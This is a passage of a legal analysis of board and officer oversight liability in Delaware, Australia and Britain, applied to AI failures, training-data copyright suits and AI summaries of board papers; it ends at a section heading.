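The decision may not apply widely. In her *Order Denying Application to Certify Interlocutory Appeal*, McCormick called the claim "unusual" because it involved both a lawyer who blew the whistle and a regulator's finding after a multi-year investigation. The key allegation was the CFPB's finding of intentional delay, which Regions denied when it settled. The Delaware Supreme Court also refused an early appeal on 15 December 2025, according to CaseMine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings*, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues observe in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay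 in Ending Illegal Practices* that judges have often declined to treat whistleblower complaints as red flags, because an accusation does not prove wrongdoing. Lee's complaint, however, was detailed, and his job had been to assess legal risk.

### Breaking the law and taking business risks

Regions' directors allegedly knew that their company was breaking the law, while Boeing's directors mostly knew that theirs was running risks. Delaware judges give two reasons why this difference matters so much. First, directors have no discretion to break the law, even when it would be profitable, so the right answer is clear in advance. Second, whether a lawful risk was worth taking is a matter of judgment, and a judge who already knows the outcome is badly placed to assess it.

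The shareholder suit over SolarWinds shows how much protection this gives directors. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's software updates, which exposed up to 18,000 customers, including US government departments. The share price fell by almost 40%. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), Judge Sam Glasscock accepted that the full board had never discussed cybersecurity, a mission-critical risk for the company, in the 26 months between its stock market listing and the discovery of the attack. Two committees shared responsibility for the subject. One of them heard a briefing in February 2019 and planned another discussion for January 2020, but it never took place.

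Glasscock still dismissed the claim. SolarWinds had been the victim of a crime, and the plaintiffs could not identify a law that the company itself had broken. They pointed to SEC guidance on disclosing cyber risks and to a guide from the New York Stock Exchange, but neither imposed binding rules on how to manage cybersecurity. He considered the February briefing "an instance of oversight" rather than a red flag, because it described the threat and the company's success so far in meeting it. The company had used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019, when an outsider alerted its technology staff, but the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone had told the directors. Glasscock called the reporting between the committees and the board subpar, but he could not infer bad faith from it. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 2023.

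Will (2026), in *Marchner v. Riley*, applied the same distinction to a bad investment. B. Riley Financial, an investment bank, helped buy out Franchise Group, a company headed by Brian Kahn, a friend of B. Riley's founder. The board considered the deal for just over an hour and, according to the complaint, saw projections from January 2023. Newer figures, available three days before the meeting, showed earnings for the year falling by nearly 30%. Kahn was later implicated in a fraud at an unrelated fund manager, Franchise Group went bankrupt, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million.

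Will dismissed the suit because an oversight claim requires directors to have consciously disregarded evidence of law-breaking "within the corporation". The fraud had happened elsewhere, and imperfect research into an investment is a business risk. Sultanian (2026) explains in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* that falling projections and debt downgrades do not indicate illegality. The directors must also have actually known of a problem, and it is not enough that they should have known.

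This distinction will probably decide most oversight claims about AI, because many AI failures break no specific law. A forecasting model may order far too much stock, a coding agent may delete a database, or a supplier may withdraw a model on which a product depends. Directors who handle warnings of such failures badly face little risk from an oversight claim, even if the losses are enormous. The risk is greater if a lending model discriminates unlawfully or a sales chatbot deceives customers in breach of consumer law. A board that knew of the violation and left the system running until it had replaced the revenue would look much like the board of Regions. Buying the system from a supplier would probably not help, since the company itself would be breaking the law by using it.

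The line between warnings of business risk and warnings of law-breaking is not completely fixed. Glasscock could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable for bad faith over business risk alone, though he knew of no Delaware case that had gone that far. Zurn wrote that a red flag must show that the company "was violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", and the second half of that phrase does not mention illegality. But she also cited a ruling that accepts only obvious and material legal violations. Legislatures can also move the line. If a statute required companies to test certain AI systems, a warning that nobody had run the tests would become a warning about law-breaking.

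### Two readings of the 2026 Boeing ruling

Lawyers disagree about how much the Boeing ruling changed. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and colleagues see a return to the older, stricter approach after several years in which more claims had survived. They note that Zurn deferred to the board's choices even though the reports described years of violations, whereas McCormick was willing in Regions to find bad faith in a delayed response.

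The other reading is that Boeing won because its board had been unusually active. Debevoise emphasises that the court faced the same basic question in 2021 and 2026 but had very different records. Wachtell Lipton (2026) concludes that liability is rare where board committees receive reports on the central risks, respond to them and document what they did. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, also stress the quality of the record, though their firm represented Boeing and the defendants.

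The facts explain most of the result. Even Yim and colleagues accept that Boeing had spent years overhauling its safety systems, that nobody had shown a deliberate decision to delay compliance, and that the blowout caused only minor injuries. McCormick might well have dismissed the case too. The judge who ruled for Boeing's directors in 2026 had ruled against them in 2021, when they had no safety committee, which also suggests that the facts mattered.

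Zurn's reasoning does seem stricter in one respect, though. McCormick read the warnings together, so a bulletin that meant little by itself became significant once Lee's complaint arrived. Zurn considered the warnings topic by topic and did not ask whether they added up to something worse. A plaintiff with several moderate warnings about the same AI system would therefore prefer McCormick's approach.

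The two judges may also differ on how strong a case must look before trial. The Regions directors complained that McCormick had applied too low a standard by asking only whether the claim was reasonably conceivable. She answered in her order that specific facts must show a claim has "some merit", but that the plaintiff need not show it will probably succeed. Until the Delaware Supreme Court addresses these points, the outcome of a borderline case may depend partly on which judge hears it.

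### Whether more reporting creates more evidence

The cases give some support to a cautious director who concludes that it is safer not to know. McCormick released the Regions directors who had retired before Lee's complaint arrived, because they could not have ignored a warning they never saw. The SolarWinds password did not count against the board for the same reason. Boeing's directors knew that the FAA had sent letters, but it helped them that the complaint did not show they knew what the letters were about. Records also give plaintiffs material to use, and Regions handed over about 20,000 pages.

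But a board that deliberately kept itself uninformed would expose itself to the other kind of oversight claim, that it never set up a reporting system. Teligent's directors defeated the red-flags claim because managers had told them so little, but they are still defending the reporting-system claim. The reports were the best evidence in favour of Boeing's directors. Zurn said that the plaintiffs' theory risked turning thorough reporting from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty, and she rejected it. Reports that described only the problems, without management's response, would have helped the plaintiffs much more.

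In SolarWinds, the directors won even though they had a thin reporting system and knew little. When no law regulates a risk, the threat of liability gives directors little reason to ask for more information. It also gives them little reason to avoid information, because a warning about a lawful business risk will seldom count as a red flag. A board therefore risks very little by asking for regular reports on how accurate its AI models are or how often they fail.

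The serious danger for directors is failing to act promptly on a report that their company is breaking the law. If they sought legal advice, they may have difficulty proving how they responded. Regions redacted the substance of its law firm's memorandum before giving it to the plaintiff, so the directors could show that they had sought advice but not what it was or whether they had followed it. Weinstein and colleagues recommend fuller minutes and lighter redaction, but revealing legal advice to help the directors may also help the people suing the company.

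## What officers must tell the board, and where carelessness is enough

In several of these cases, directors escaped liability partly because the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had given the board the crucial warning. Plaintiffs may then do better to sue the executives who withheld it. In Delaware, officers are liable for a failure of oversight only if they acted in bad faith. In Australia, carelessness is enough, and a regulator can bring the case.

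### Officers' oversight duty in Delaware

Until 2023, no Delaware court had expressly held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The question arose in a shareholder lawsuit over David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 until the board dismissed him in November 2019. In October 2016, more than a dozen restaurant workers complained of sexual harassment to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and workers in over thirty cities walked out. More complaints and a ten-city strike followed in 2018. The shareholders alleged that Fairhurst had ignored these warnings and had harassed employees himself. The company's records contained no sign that he raised the subject with directors before June 2019.

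Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, held that officers owe a duty of oversight. A board meets only a few times a year, so it cannot oversee much unless full-time managers gather information and pass it on. The Delaware Supreme Court had already ruled in 2009 that officers owe the same duties as directors. Officers are also the company's agents, and agency law requires agents to pass on facts that their principal would want to know. Laster added that without such a duty, a board could not sue an executive who had kept a serious problem from it.

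An officer must therefore try in good faith to set up reporting within his or her area, and must either deal with red flags or report them to someone higher up. Laster considered making officers liable for gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. There was a case for this stricter standard because officers work full time, know more than outside directors and earn more. He decided to require bad faith instead, largely for the same reasons it is required for directors. He also noted that a large company's losses can far exceed one person's share of responsibility for them.

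Laster dismissed the case against the directors on 1 March 2023, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports. The oversight claim against Fairhurst had survived his earlier ruling, but he dismissed it the same month, according to Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive from Potential Caremark Liability* (2023). The directors could still judge impartially whether to sue their former colleague, so the decision was theirs. Laster had said in his first opinion that the futility rule, rather than any gap in officers' duties, would limit such suits.

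A new board or a bankruptcy trustee is therefore more likely than a shareholder to enforce the duty, much as Teligent's court-appointed administrator is doing against the company's former officers.

### Which officer answers for AI

Laster's rule is easy to apply where a company has defined its executives' jobs clearly, though he did not discuss AI. The chief executive and the chief compliance officer usually oversee the whole company. Other officers are responsible for their own areas, so the chief financial officer must oversee financial reporting systems and the chief legal officer must oversee legal ones, while the head of sales is responsible for neither. The board can reassign these responsibilities as it likes.

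AI systems tend to cut across officers' areas of responsibility. Suppose a bank's customer-service agent starts telling borrowers that they have no right to dispute a charge. The technology chief sees the error rate, the legal chief knows which law the advice breaks, the risk chief compiles the report for the board, and the head of customer service uses the tool every day. Each could plausibly say that reporting the problem was someone else's job. Appointing a chief AI officer helps only if the board gives that person responsibility for systems in use and a way to report to directors. An AI chief hired to spread the technology through the company might have no oversight duty beyond that work. The simplest fix is for the board to assign each important system an officer who must report its failures.

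Officers are less free to leave a problem to others when the company is breaking the law. Laster wrote that an officer with credible information of a violation cannot dismiss it as "not in my area". The technology chief in the example would probably have to speak up after learning that the advice was unlawful. But Fairhurst's case concerned his own department, so Laster did not have to decide how far this exception goes.

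### The Star Entertainment executives

Section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same office, with the same responsibilities, at a company in the same circumstances. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, can ask the Federal Court to fine people who breach this duty and ban them from managing companies. ASIC does not have to prove bad faith, and it does not need the board's approval to sue.

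In December 2022 ASIC sued eleven current and former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a casino operator. Much of the case concerned Suncity, Star's largest junket. Junkets bring high-spending gamblers to casinos, and Suncity had its own gaming room at Star. Star's turnover from Suncity reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Star's chief executive, Matthias Bekier, did not tell the board about suspicious conduct by Suncity's staff in 2018 and 2019. The staff had delivered money to the service desk in cooler bags and used blankets to hide from security cameras, according to Michael West Media's *Ex-Star boss in breach over 'dysfunctional' culture* (2026).

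The rest of the case was largely about China UnionPay bank cards. China UnionPay did not allow customers to use the cards for gambling, but Star let them do so. Between 2013 and 2019 Star's customers withdrew more than A$900 million with the cards from National Australia Bank machines at its casinos. When the bank asked Star to confirm that the money was not funding gambling, Star sent a reply in November 2019 that the judge later called "badly misleading". Paula Martin, the general counsel, had approved it. Neither she nor Bekier properly informed the board about the cards.

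On 5 March 2026, in *ASIC v Bekier*, Judge Michael Lee found that Martin had breached her duty on all three occasions ASIC alleged. He found against Bekier on four of seven (Hanrahan 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). Bekier's breaches concerned Suncity in each of the two years, the cards, and a KPMG report that identified weaknesses in Star's controls on money laundering. The court cleared him over approving more credit for two junkets. He was therefore liable mostly for how he handled warnings, not for his commercial decisions.

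In Lee (2026), *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment) [2026] FCA 756*, the judge noted that Bekier had been the main channel between management and the board. His job included taking all reasonable steps to tell directors about legal, financial and reputational risks. Martin had been company secretary and general counsel, and later also chief legal and risk officer. Seah and Marazita, in *ASIC v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196*, point out that holding more than one role did not reduce her responsibility. A general counsel who takes on AI risk as an extra role should expect the same treatment.

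The court fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. It fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven years. Two other executives had admitted breaches before the trial ended. The chief casino officer paid A$180,000 and accepted an 18-month ban, and the finance chief paid A$60,000 and accepted a nine-month ban. The damage to Bekier's career may matter more to him than the fine, since he testified that several recruiters had told him the proceedings had effectively ended his chances of a senior job anywhere in the world. He and Martin both filed appeals on 14 July 2026, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026).

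Some of this conduct went well beyond carelessness. Lee found that Martin knew the reply to the bank was misleading, and a Delaware court might well have inferred bad faith from that. One finding against Bekier better illustrates the lower standard. After a warning letter about the cards in 2020, he did not ask to see everything Star had told its bank, and Lee held that a reasonable director would have asked. In Delaware, failing to ask would not by itself support an oversight claim. Lawyers Weekly's *Top casino lawyer challenges findings into disclosure duties* reports that Bekier is appealing the finding.

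### Why the other directors won

Star's seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not manage the company, faced the same standard of reasonable care and won. They could rely on Bekier and Martin to report serious risks. Neither executive had done so, and the directors had no reason to distrust either of them. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* adds that some of the relevant information reached the board, but in appendices or in reports where the chief executive understated it. ASIC also had to prove the particular breaches it had alleged. Hanrahan explains that ASIC could not show that a reasonable director, knowing only what these directors knew, would have taken the steps it specified. ASIC told the court that it would not appeal.

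Lee later warned readers not to take this as praise for the board. The evidence had not shown that the directors were vigilant and questioned what they heard, and he was struck by how little they had pursued obvious risks. He attributed their success to the way ASIC framed its case, so they might have fared worse if ASIC had framed it differently.

In an earlier Australian case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court found that the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre owner, including its outside directors, had breached their duty of care by approving accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on managers and auditors, but they knew, or should have known, about the debts and could have noticed the error by reading the accounts carefully. Judge John Middleton called it a "core, irreducible requirement" that directors take reasonable steps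 to be able to guide and monitor management.

Centro's directors could have caught the mistake, whereas Star's had received incomplete information from people they had reason to trust. Like Star's directors, a board that receives a reassuring summary of an AI system's performance can usually rely on it. That reliance would be harder to defend if another paper for the same meeting showed that complaints about the system had tripled. Under the Australian test, directors lose the right to rely on managers once ordinary care would have revealed a reason for doubt, but a red-flags claim in Delaware requires actual knowledge.

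### Overloaded papers and private AI summaries

The Star directors also argued that nobody could expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly when some critical papers arrived minutes beforehand. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of AI in corporate governance* that Lee criticised this argument. Following *Healey*, he held that a board can and must control the information it receives.

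He did think long board papers were a real problem. *AI and board reporting*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, quotes his remark that the "modest bundle" of papers directors once received now resembles "an electronic publishing project". Directors read what looks central, skim the rest and assume that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming. Managers have a reason to include everything, because then they can't be accused of leaving something out. Star's directors won because of what managers had failed to tell them, and the length of the papers was no excuse. A board that lets AI incident reports get buried in an appendix should not expect to be excused because its papers were long.

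Lee then turned to directors who use AI to help them read their board papers. It is unclear how many do. AICD says such use is limited because many directors lack access to approved tools or worry about the legal risk. But the website Shadow AI Watch cites a 2025 survey in which half of US public-company directors said they used generative AI to prepare for meetings, while only 22% of boards had formal policies on AI governance or ethics. Lee thought it "jejune to deny" that many directors were using AI informally.

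He worried about "a quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without any policy agreed by the board, though he did not object to the help itself. He wanted boards to adopt formal policies, managers to be open about using AI to prepare papers, and directors to be open about using it to read them. The duty of care remains personal, so a director who has read only a summary is still responsible for understanding what the board received.

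These remarks did not affect anyone's liability and do not bind later courts, but directors have little other guidance because *Bekier* is, according to Sharry and colleagues, the first Australian case to deal with AI in the boardroom. If a manager uses AI to condense an incident log into two pages, and a director uses AI to condense those pages into a paragraph, a serious failure can be left out without anyone deciding to omit it. A director who never opened the original paper might have been careless under section 180(1).

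In Delaware, a director who missed a warning in this way would rarely have acted in bad faith. But Section 141's protection for relying on others may not help, because a summary a director generates privately is not obviously a report from an officer, an employee or a chosen expert. Private use also leaves evidence, and Sharry and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit may be able to obtain AI chats like any other document. If the tool pointed out a violation, the chat could prove that the director knew about it.

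### The British duty of care

British law requires a similar degree of fault to Australian law, but the company or its liquidator usually has to enforce it. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. A court asks what it could reasonably expect from someone doing that director's job, and raises the standard if the director has greater knowledge or experience. A machine-learning specialist on a board would therefore face a higher standard on AI than the other directors. British companies cannot limit directors' liability with a Delaware-style exculpation clause, because section 232 makes such clauses void.

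A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf needs the court's permission, and no regulator can seek fines for a breach of section 174, whereas ASIC can for a breach of section 180. Courts can still disqualify directors for incompetence. After one trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, the High Court disqualified several of the bank's former directors. It held that directors may delegate a task but must still supervise the people who do it. The same principle should apply when a director delegates a task to an executive who uses AI.

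### One omission under two systems

Suppose a company's chief risk officer learns that an AI agent is giving customers unlawful advice, and leaves this out of the quarterly report to the board. The agent keeps running for six months, and the company then must pay refunds and a fine. The table shows who would be at risk.

| Person | Delaware | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Risk chief who hid the problem | Liable if the concealment was in bad faith, which would be a natural inference | Liable |
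| Risk chief who misjudged it as minor | Probably not liable | Liable if a reasonable risk chief would have reported it |
| General counsel who knew and assumed the risk chief would report it | Liable only if the silence was in bad faith | Liable if a reasonable general counsel would have made sure the board knew |
| Chief executive who did not know | Liable only for making no good-faith effort to set up reporting | Liable if reasonable care would have uncovered the problem |
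| Outside directors who received no hint of it | Not liable if they had tried in good faith to set up a reporting system | Probably not liable |
| Outside directors who saw a surge in complaints and asked nothing | Liable only if they knew it meant law-breaking and consciously ignored it | Liable if a reasonable director would have asked |

Delaware law may be slightly stricter on the careless risk chief than the table suggests. Laster cited a 2010 ruling that an officer can be liable for failing, through gross negligence, to share important information. An exculpation clause would not protect the risk chief in a derivative suit. But the misjudgment would have to be close to reckless, and a claim of this kind failed against Teligent's officers.

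Even the strong claim against a risk chief who hid the problem might never reach a Delaware court. The outside directors knew nothing about the problem, so they could decide impartially whether the company should sue, and they might prefer to dismiss the risk chief quietly. ASIC could sue regardless of what the board wanted, but it has limited resources, and its case against Star involved a heavily regulated casino with links to suspected organised crime. ASIC might not pursue a case over an ordinary retailer's faulty chatbot.

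The evidence would also be harder to get in Delaware. The best proof of bad faith might be a draft of the quarterly report from which the risk chief had deleted the item. Since the draft never went to the board, a shareholder would have no automatic right to see it, but a new board or a bankruptcy trustee could find it in the company's files.

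## How the liability test applies to AI

Delaware courts have not yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI. In 2026, shareholders began bringing such claims in federal courts on the West Coast, suing the leaders of Adobe, Microsoft, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. No court appears to have decided any of these cases by early December 2026. The cases mainly concern the data the companies used to train their models, so they are of little help in predicting how a judge would treat a model that fails in use.

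### The suits over training data

A union pension fund sued fourteen current and former directors and officers of Adobe on 24 April 2026, in the Northern District of California. The *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Wissbroecker and Notis, 2026) alleges that Adobe trained SlimLM, a family of small language models for handling phone documents, on a dataset that included Books3, a collection of about 196,640 pirated books. Most of the warnings that Adobe allegedly had were lawsuits against other AI companies, which the complaint calls "blazing red flags". Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle one of them. Books3 had also become unavailable in October 2023 because of reported infringement, and copyright holders sued Adobe itself in December 2025 and February 2026.

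The fund claims that Adobe now faces huge copyright damages and wasted nearly $2.5 billion buying back its own shares at inflated prices. It also blames the copyright suits for a fall of more than 25% in the share price. A second derivative suit followed in June, according to Daily Journal's *Adobe hit with derivative suit over AI training claims* (2026). By 21 August, Adobe had asked for both cases to go to the judge hearing the copyright class actions, while the shareholders had asked a different judge to combine the two cases, according to *Adobe seeks to relate recently filed securities derivative suits* (2026) on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

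Eric Anderson, a Microsoft shareholder, sued fourteen of its directors and officers in the Western District of Washington on 30 June 2026. The warnings in his *Shareholder Derivative Complaint for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2026) are more direct, because authors had been suing Microsoft itself since 2023. Nearly 400 newspaper publishers also sued it in June 2026. Anderson alleges that Microsoft helped OpenAI train models on copyrighted books by investing more than $13 billion and supplying the computing power, and that the board received regular reports on AI strategy and approved the main decisions. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New copyright shareholder derivative suit v. Microsoft, its directors & officers* (2026), he also alleges that the directors approved proxy statements, the documents shareholders receive before a vote, that opposed shareholder proposals about copyright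 risk. He attributes the alleged harm to the copyright violations and to misleading statements, some of them about problems with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

The Alphabet suit is the newest and largest. Phil Rosen sued thirteen directors and officers in the Northern District of California on 11 November 2026, alleging that Google trained its models on books, images, music and recorded voices without permission. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Rosen connects the alleged training to $169.6 billion of share buybacks but does not specify damages. *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the alleged warnings include earlier suits against Google, such as a biometric privacy case that it settled for $100 million. Alphabet had not responded by 29 November.

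Rosen also wants the court to order better board oversight of copyright and privacy compliance. A settlement could include similar reforms. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on its compliance systems to end a derivative suit about antitrust violations, as Reuters reported in *Google to spend $500 million revamping compliance in shareholder settlement* (2025).

These cases are less independent than they look. David Wissbroecker signed the complaints against the leaders of both Adobe and Alphabet, and he is also counsel in a suit that Rosen brought in August over Apple's training data. The *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* on behalf of Apple (Bottini and Wissbroecker, 2026) repeats much of the Adobe complaint word for word. The Adobe complaint even alleges that Adobe overpaid for "Apple common stock".

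The theory would probably be hard to establish under Delaware law. In the Regions Bank case, McCormick gave no weight to other banks' settlements because nothing showed that the directors knew of them. Even an Adobe director who had followed the Anthropic case closely would be liable only if they also knew that Adobe used similar data. The pension fund cites no board paper that mentioned the dataset, and it often alleges only that the directors "knew or should have known". The fund relies on public statements that Adobe's Firefly models used licensed content, but the research paper it quotes about the disputed dataset describes SlimLM rather than Firefly.

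Microsoft's directors could hardly deny knowing about lawsuits against their company. But a lawsuit is only an accusation, and AI companies dispute that training on copyrighted work is illegal. In June 2025, however, a federal judge refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. After that ruling, a board that learned of pirated books in its company's training data would have had a much clearer warning.

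Delaware law will not govern all of these suits. Adobe is incorporated in Delaware, Microsoft in Washington state, and Apple in California. A California exculpation clause cannot protect directors from damages for "an unexcused pattern of inattention" that amounts to abandoning their duty. Apple's directors might therefore be liable for neglect that a Delaware court would not call bad faith.

### Suits over failures in use

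The closest precedent for an AI outage is a failure of ordinary software. In July 2024 a fault at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. A shareholder sued the company's leaders that September over the damage to its reputation, its legal exposure and the pay they had received, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Board Sued Over Cost of 'Largest IT Outage' Ever* (2024). In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a related investor class action about the company's software testing, according to Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Shareholders Drop Board Suit Over Massive IT Outage* (2026) reports that shareholders dropped the derivative case in April. No court therefore decided whether the board had overseen the testing properly.

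That suit was against the supplier's own board. Delta Air Lines, a customer, lost about $500 million and cancelled more than 7,000 flights. It sued CrowdStrike, and a Georgia judge allowed most of the case to continue, according to Techzine's *CrowdStrike wins in lawsuit with shareholders over outage*.

New Mexico's case against Meta concerns misbehaviour, but the state brought it and any recovery would not go to the company. Storyboard18 reports in *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* that internal documents filed in court allegedly show Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companion chatbots although safety staff had warned of sexual or romantic interactions. The state obtained these documents through discovery, which a shareholder cannot use before filing a complaint. A shareholder who used them in a derivative suit would still need to show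 that enough of Meta's other directors had ignored the same warnings or could not judge Zuckerberg impartially.

The D&O Diary expects litigation over AI bias, privacy and injuries to lead to more claims against directors, much as the copyright cases have, but warns that derivative suits face "formidable defenses".

### A lender, a retailer and a health insurer

The invented cases below concern Delaware companies whose charters contain an exculpation clause. In each, a shareholder sues the directors after an AI failure costs the company a lot of money.

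In a hypothetical case, a lender's core product is loan decisions made by an AI scoring model. Its board has never discussed the model, which turns out to discriminate by race, and the lender pays a large settlement to a state attorney general. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, describes a similar real case. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general settled with a student lender whose AI underwriting had produced unequal results by race and immigration status.

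The shareholder's claim that the board never set up a reporting system would have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. Scoring is as basic to this lender as food safety was to Blue Bell, and lending law regulates it. The shareholder also has a right to the minutes and can show that they never mention the model. The result would probably change if a board committee had regularly received reports on the model's accuracy and fairness. SolarWinds' directors won partly because two committees were responsible for cybersecurity. The claim would also be much weaker if the model had only misjudged which borrowers would default in a recession, because the lender would then have lost money without breaking the law.

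The retailer runs its ordering, pricing and customer service on one supplier's model. When the supplier has an outage, the retailer stops trading for four days. Its shareholder has the weakest of the three claims, however large the loss, because the company broke no law. Depending on one supplier is a business risk, like ProAssurance's decision to insure a large and risky client. The claim would probably fail even if a manager had warned the directors about the dependence and they had decided a backup was too expensive.

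A legal requirement could change that. Suppose the retailer also owns pharmacies, and the model performs a safety check that the law requires before they dispense certain drugs. If the directors knew the pharmacies would keep dispensing without the check during an outage, and did nothing, they would have ignored a warning of law-breaking. In Australia, the regulator could argue that a reasonable director would have insisted on a backup even if the law did not require the check.

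The health insurer uses a model to decide claims. Its board sees three reports that the model is denying claims unlawfully and takes no action, and the insurer later pays refunds and fines. The shareholder's case is strongest here because the reports document what the directors knew. They also describe the same conduct that caused the loss, and much of the Boeing complaint failed because it lacked that connection. The insurer's board also does less than Regions' directors, who hired a law firm and eventually ended the fees.

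If each report had also described a repair under way, such as human review of every denial, the insurer's directors would look more like Boeing's, even if the repair failed. The wording of the reports also matters. A general counsel's statement that the denials break state law is a much clearer warning than a chart showing that more patients are winning their appeals.

The outcome could depend on which directors read the reports. If only a four-member committee of an eleven-member board saw them, the other seven directors could probably decide impartially whether the company should sue. A shareholder suit filed without first asking the board to sue would then fail, even if all four committee members had acted in bad faith.

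### When AI filters what the board sees

The insurer's directors did receive the reports. AI increasingly affects whether such reports exist, because companies use it to monitor compliance, spot suspicious payments and sort employees' complaints. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that these tools are part of the reporting system. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have the models tested and supervised, but do not have to understand how they work. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera adds that boards should know where the tools operate and why they matter, and should periodically reconsider whether to rely on them.

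This much follows from *Caremark*, whatever technology the reporting system uses. The harder case is when the tool misses something. Matera accepts that directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appeared, so he looks for "second-order red flags", signs that the monitoring itself is failing. The number of alerts might fall or stay oddly stable, or the tool might find nothing while regulators and whistleblowers report problems. In his view, directors who see such signs and do nothing may be acting in bad faith.

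That would be difficult to prove. Suppose a bank's directors learn that its payment monitor raised half as many alerts as the year before. Crime may have fallen, staff may have removed false alarms, or the model may have stopped recognising a common type of fraud. A careful director would ask which of these had happened. But the figure does not point to any violation, and under Zurn's test it would probably be a "yellow flag" at most. The case would be much stronger if a regulator then wrote to the board about suspicious payments that the bank had failed to report, though mainly because of the letter rather than the drop in alerts.

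Matera also cites *Stone v. Ritter* as a case in which liability depended on directors failing to respond to repeated violations. The case supports his point less than he suggests, because no red flags had reached the directors and they won.

His argument works better against a board that never asks about the tool. Under McCormick's approach in Teligent, directors who left an AI tool to monitor a central legal risk for years without seeing a test result would find it hard to show that they were trying to oversee that risk. But an honest but superficial annual review would probably protect them, as AmSouth's imperfect programme protected its board. Officers are more exposed because they are closer to the tool. An officer who knows that a filter is discarding serious complaints and leaves it running has done much the same as an executive who deletes those complaints from a board paper.

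### Whether adopting AI always engages the duty

Meson claims that deploying AI always engages the oversight duty, but he qualifies this by writing that the duty "scales with criticality". He thinks it almost certainly applies where AI performs a core function such as credit decisions, money-laundering checks, hiring or insurance underwriting. The lender and the health insurer fit that description. The retailer suffered the most visible failure, but its pricing tool does not perform a core function of this kind.

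The opposing view, that most AI failures are business risk, fits the decided cases better, but it is easy to overstate. Although the United States has no general AI statute, existing law covers a good deal of AI use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has said there are "no exceptions to the federal consumer financial protection laws for new technologies", as Meson notes, and the federal employment regulator holds employers responsible for discriminatory screening tools even if a vendor supplied them. In lending, insurance, hiring and health care, an AI mistake that looks technical may well break the law.

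How a company uses an AI tool matters more than its decision to adopt it, as in hiring. Few companies would count recruitment among their central risks, so a board could probably leave a CV-screening tool to managers without facing a claim that it had no reporting system. If the directors then read a credible report that the tool was illegally rejecting women, they would have to respond. Their duty would come from discrimination law and the report, and would be the same if a human recruiter were rejecting the women.

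### Directors' liability insurance

Directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance pays for defending such claims and often for settling them. It matters particularly in derivative suits, because Delaware law lets a company cover its directors' legal expenses but generally not the money they pay to the company in a settlement. Insurers are paying under Meta's $190 million settlement of the oversight claim that went to trial in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but the exclusion often applies only after a final court judgment, so directors accused of bad faith have a strong reason to settle.

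Many policies also exclude claims that a company brings against its own directors. Wissbroecker and Notis argue that Adobe's board therefore could not be expected to sue itself, because the directors would lose their cover, whereas a derivative suit would preserve it. This argument applies to almost any company with such a policy, so it is unlikely to persuade a judge.

The D&O Diary uses the Microsoft suit to explain "silent AI", meaning AI losses that fall under policies whose insurers never intended to cover them. A D&O policy would not normally pay for copyright infringement, but it may pay when a shareholder alleges that the directors breached their duties by allowing it. Several insurers have written AI exclusions in response, but in 2026 companies could easily find cover without them because insurers were competing hard for business. That may change when the market tightens. An exclusion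 for every claim connected with AI could then leave the health insurer's directors without cover, even though their wrongdoing was ignoring three reports.

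## Internal-control frameworks and what auditors test

Delaware directors can meet their oversight duty with a mediocre reporting system if they are sincere about it. Managers and auditors work to more detailed standards, particularly for internal control over financial reporting. At larger companies, an outside auditor also tests that control. The testing covers any AI system that helps produce the accounts. If the controls over such a system are weak enough, the company must tell investors that its controls are ineffective, though the directors will rarely be personally liable.

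### The COSO framework

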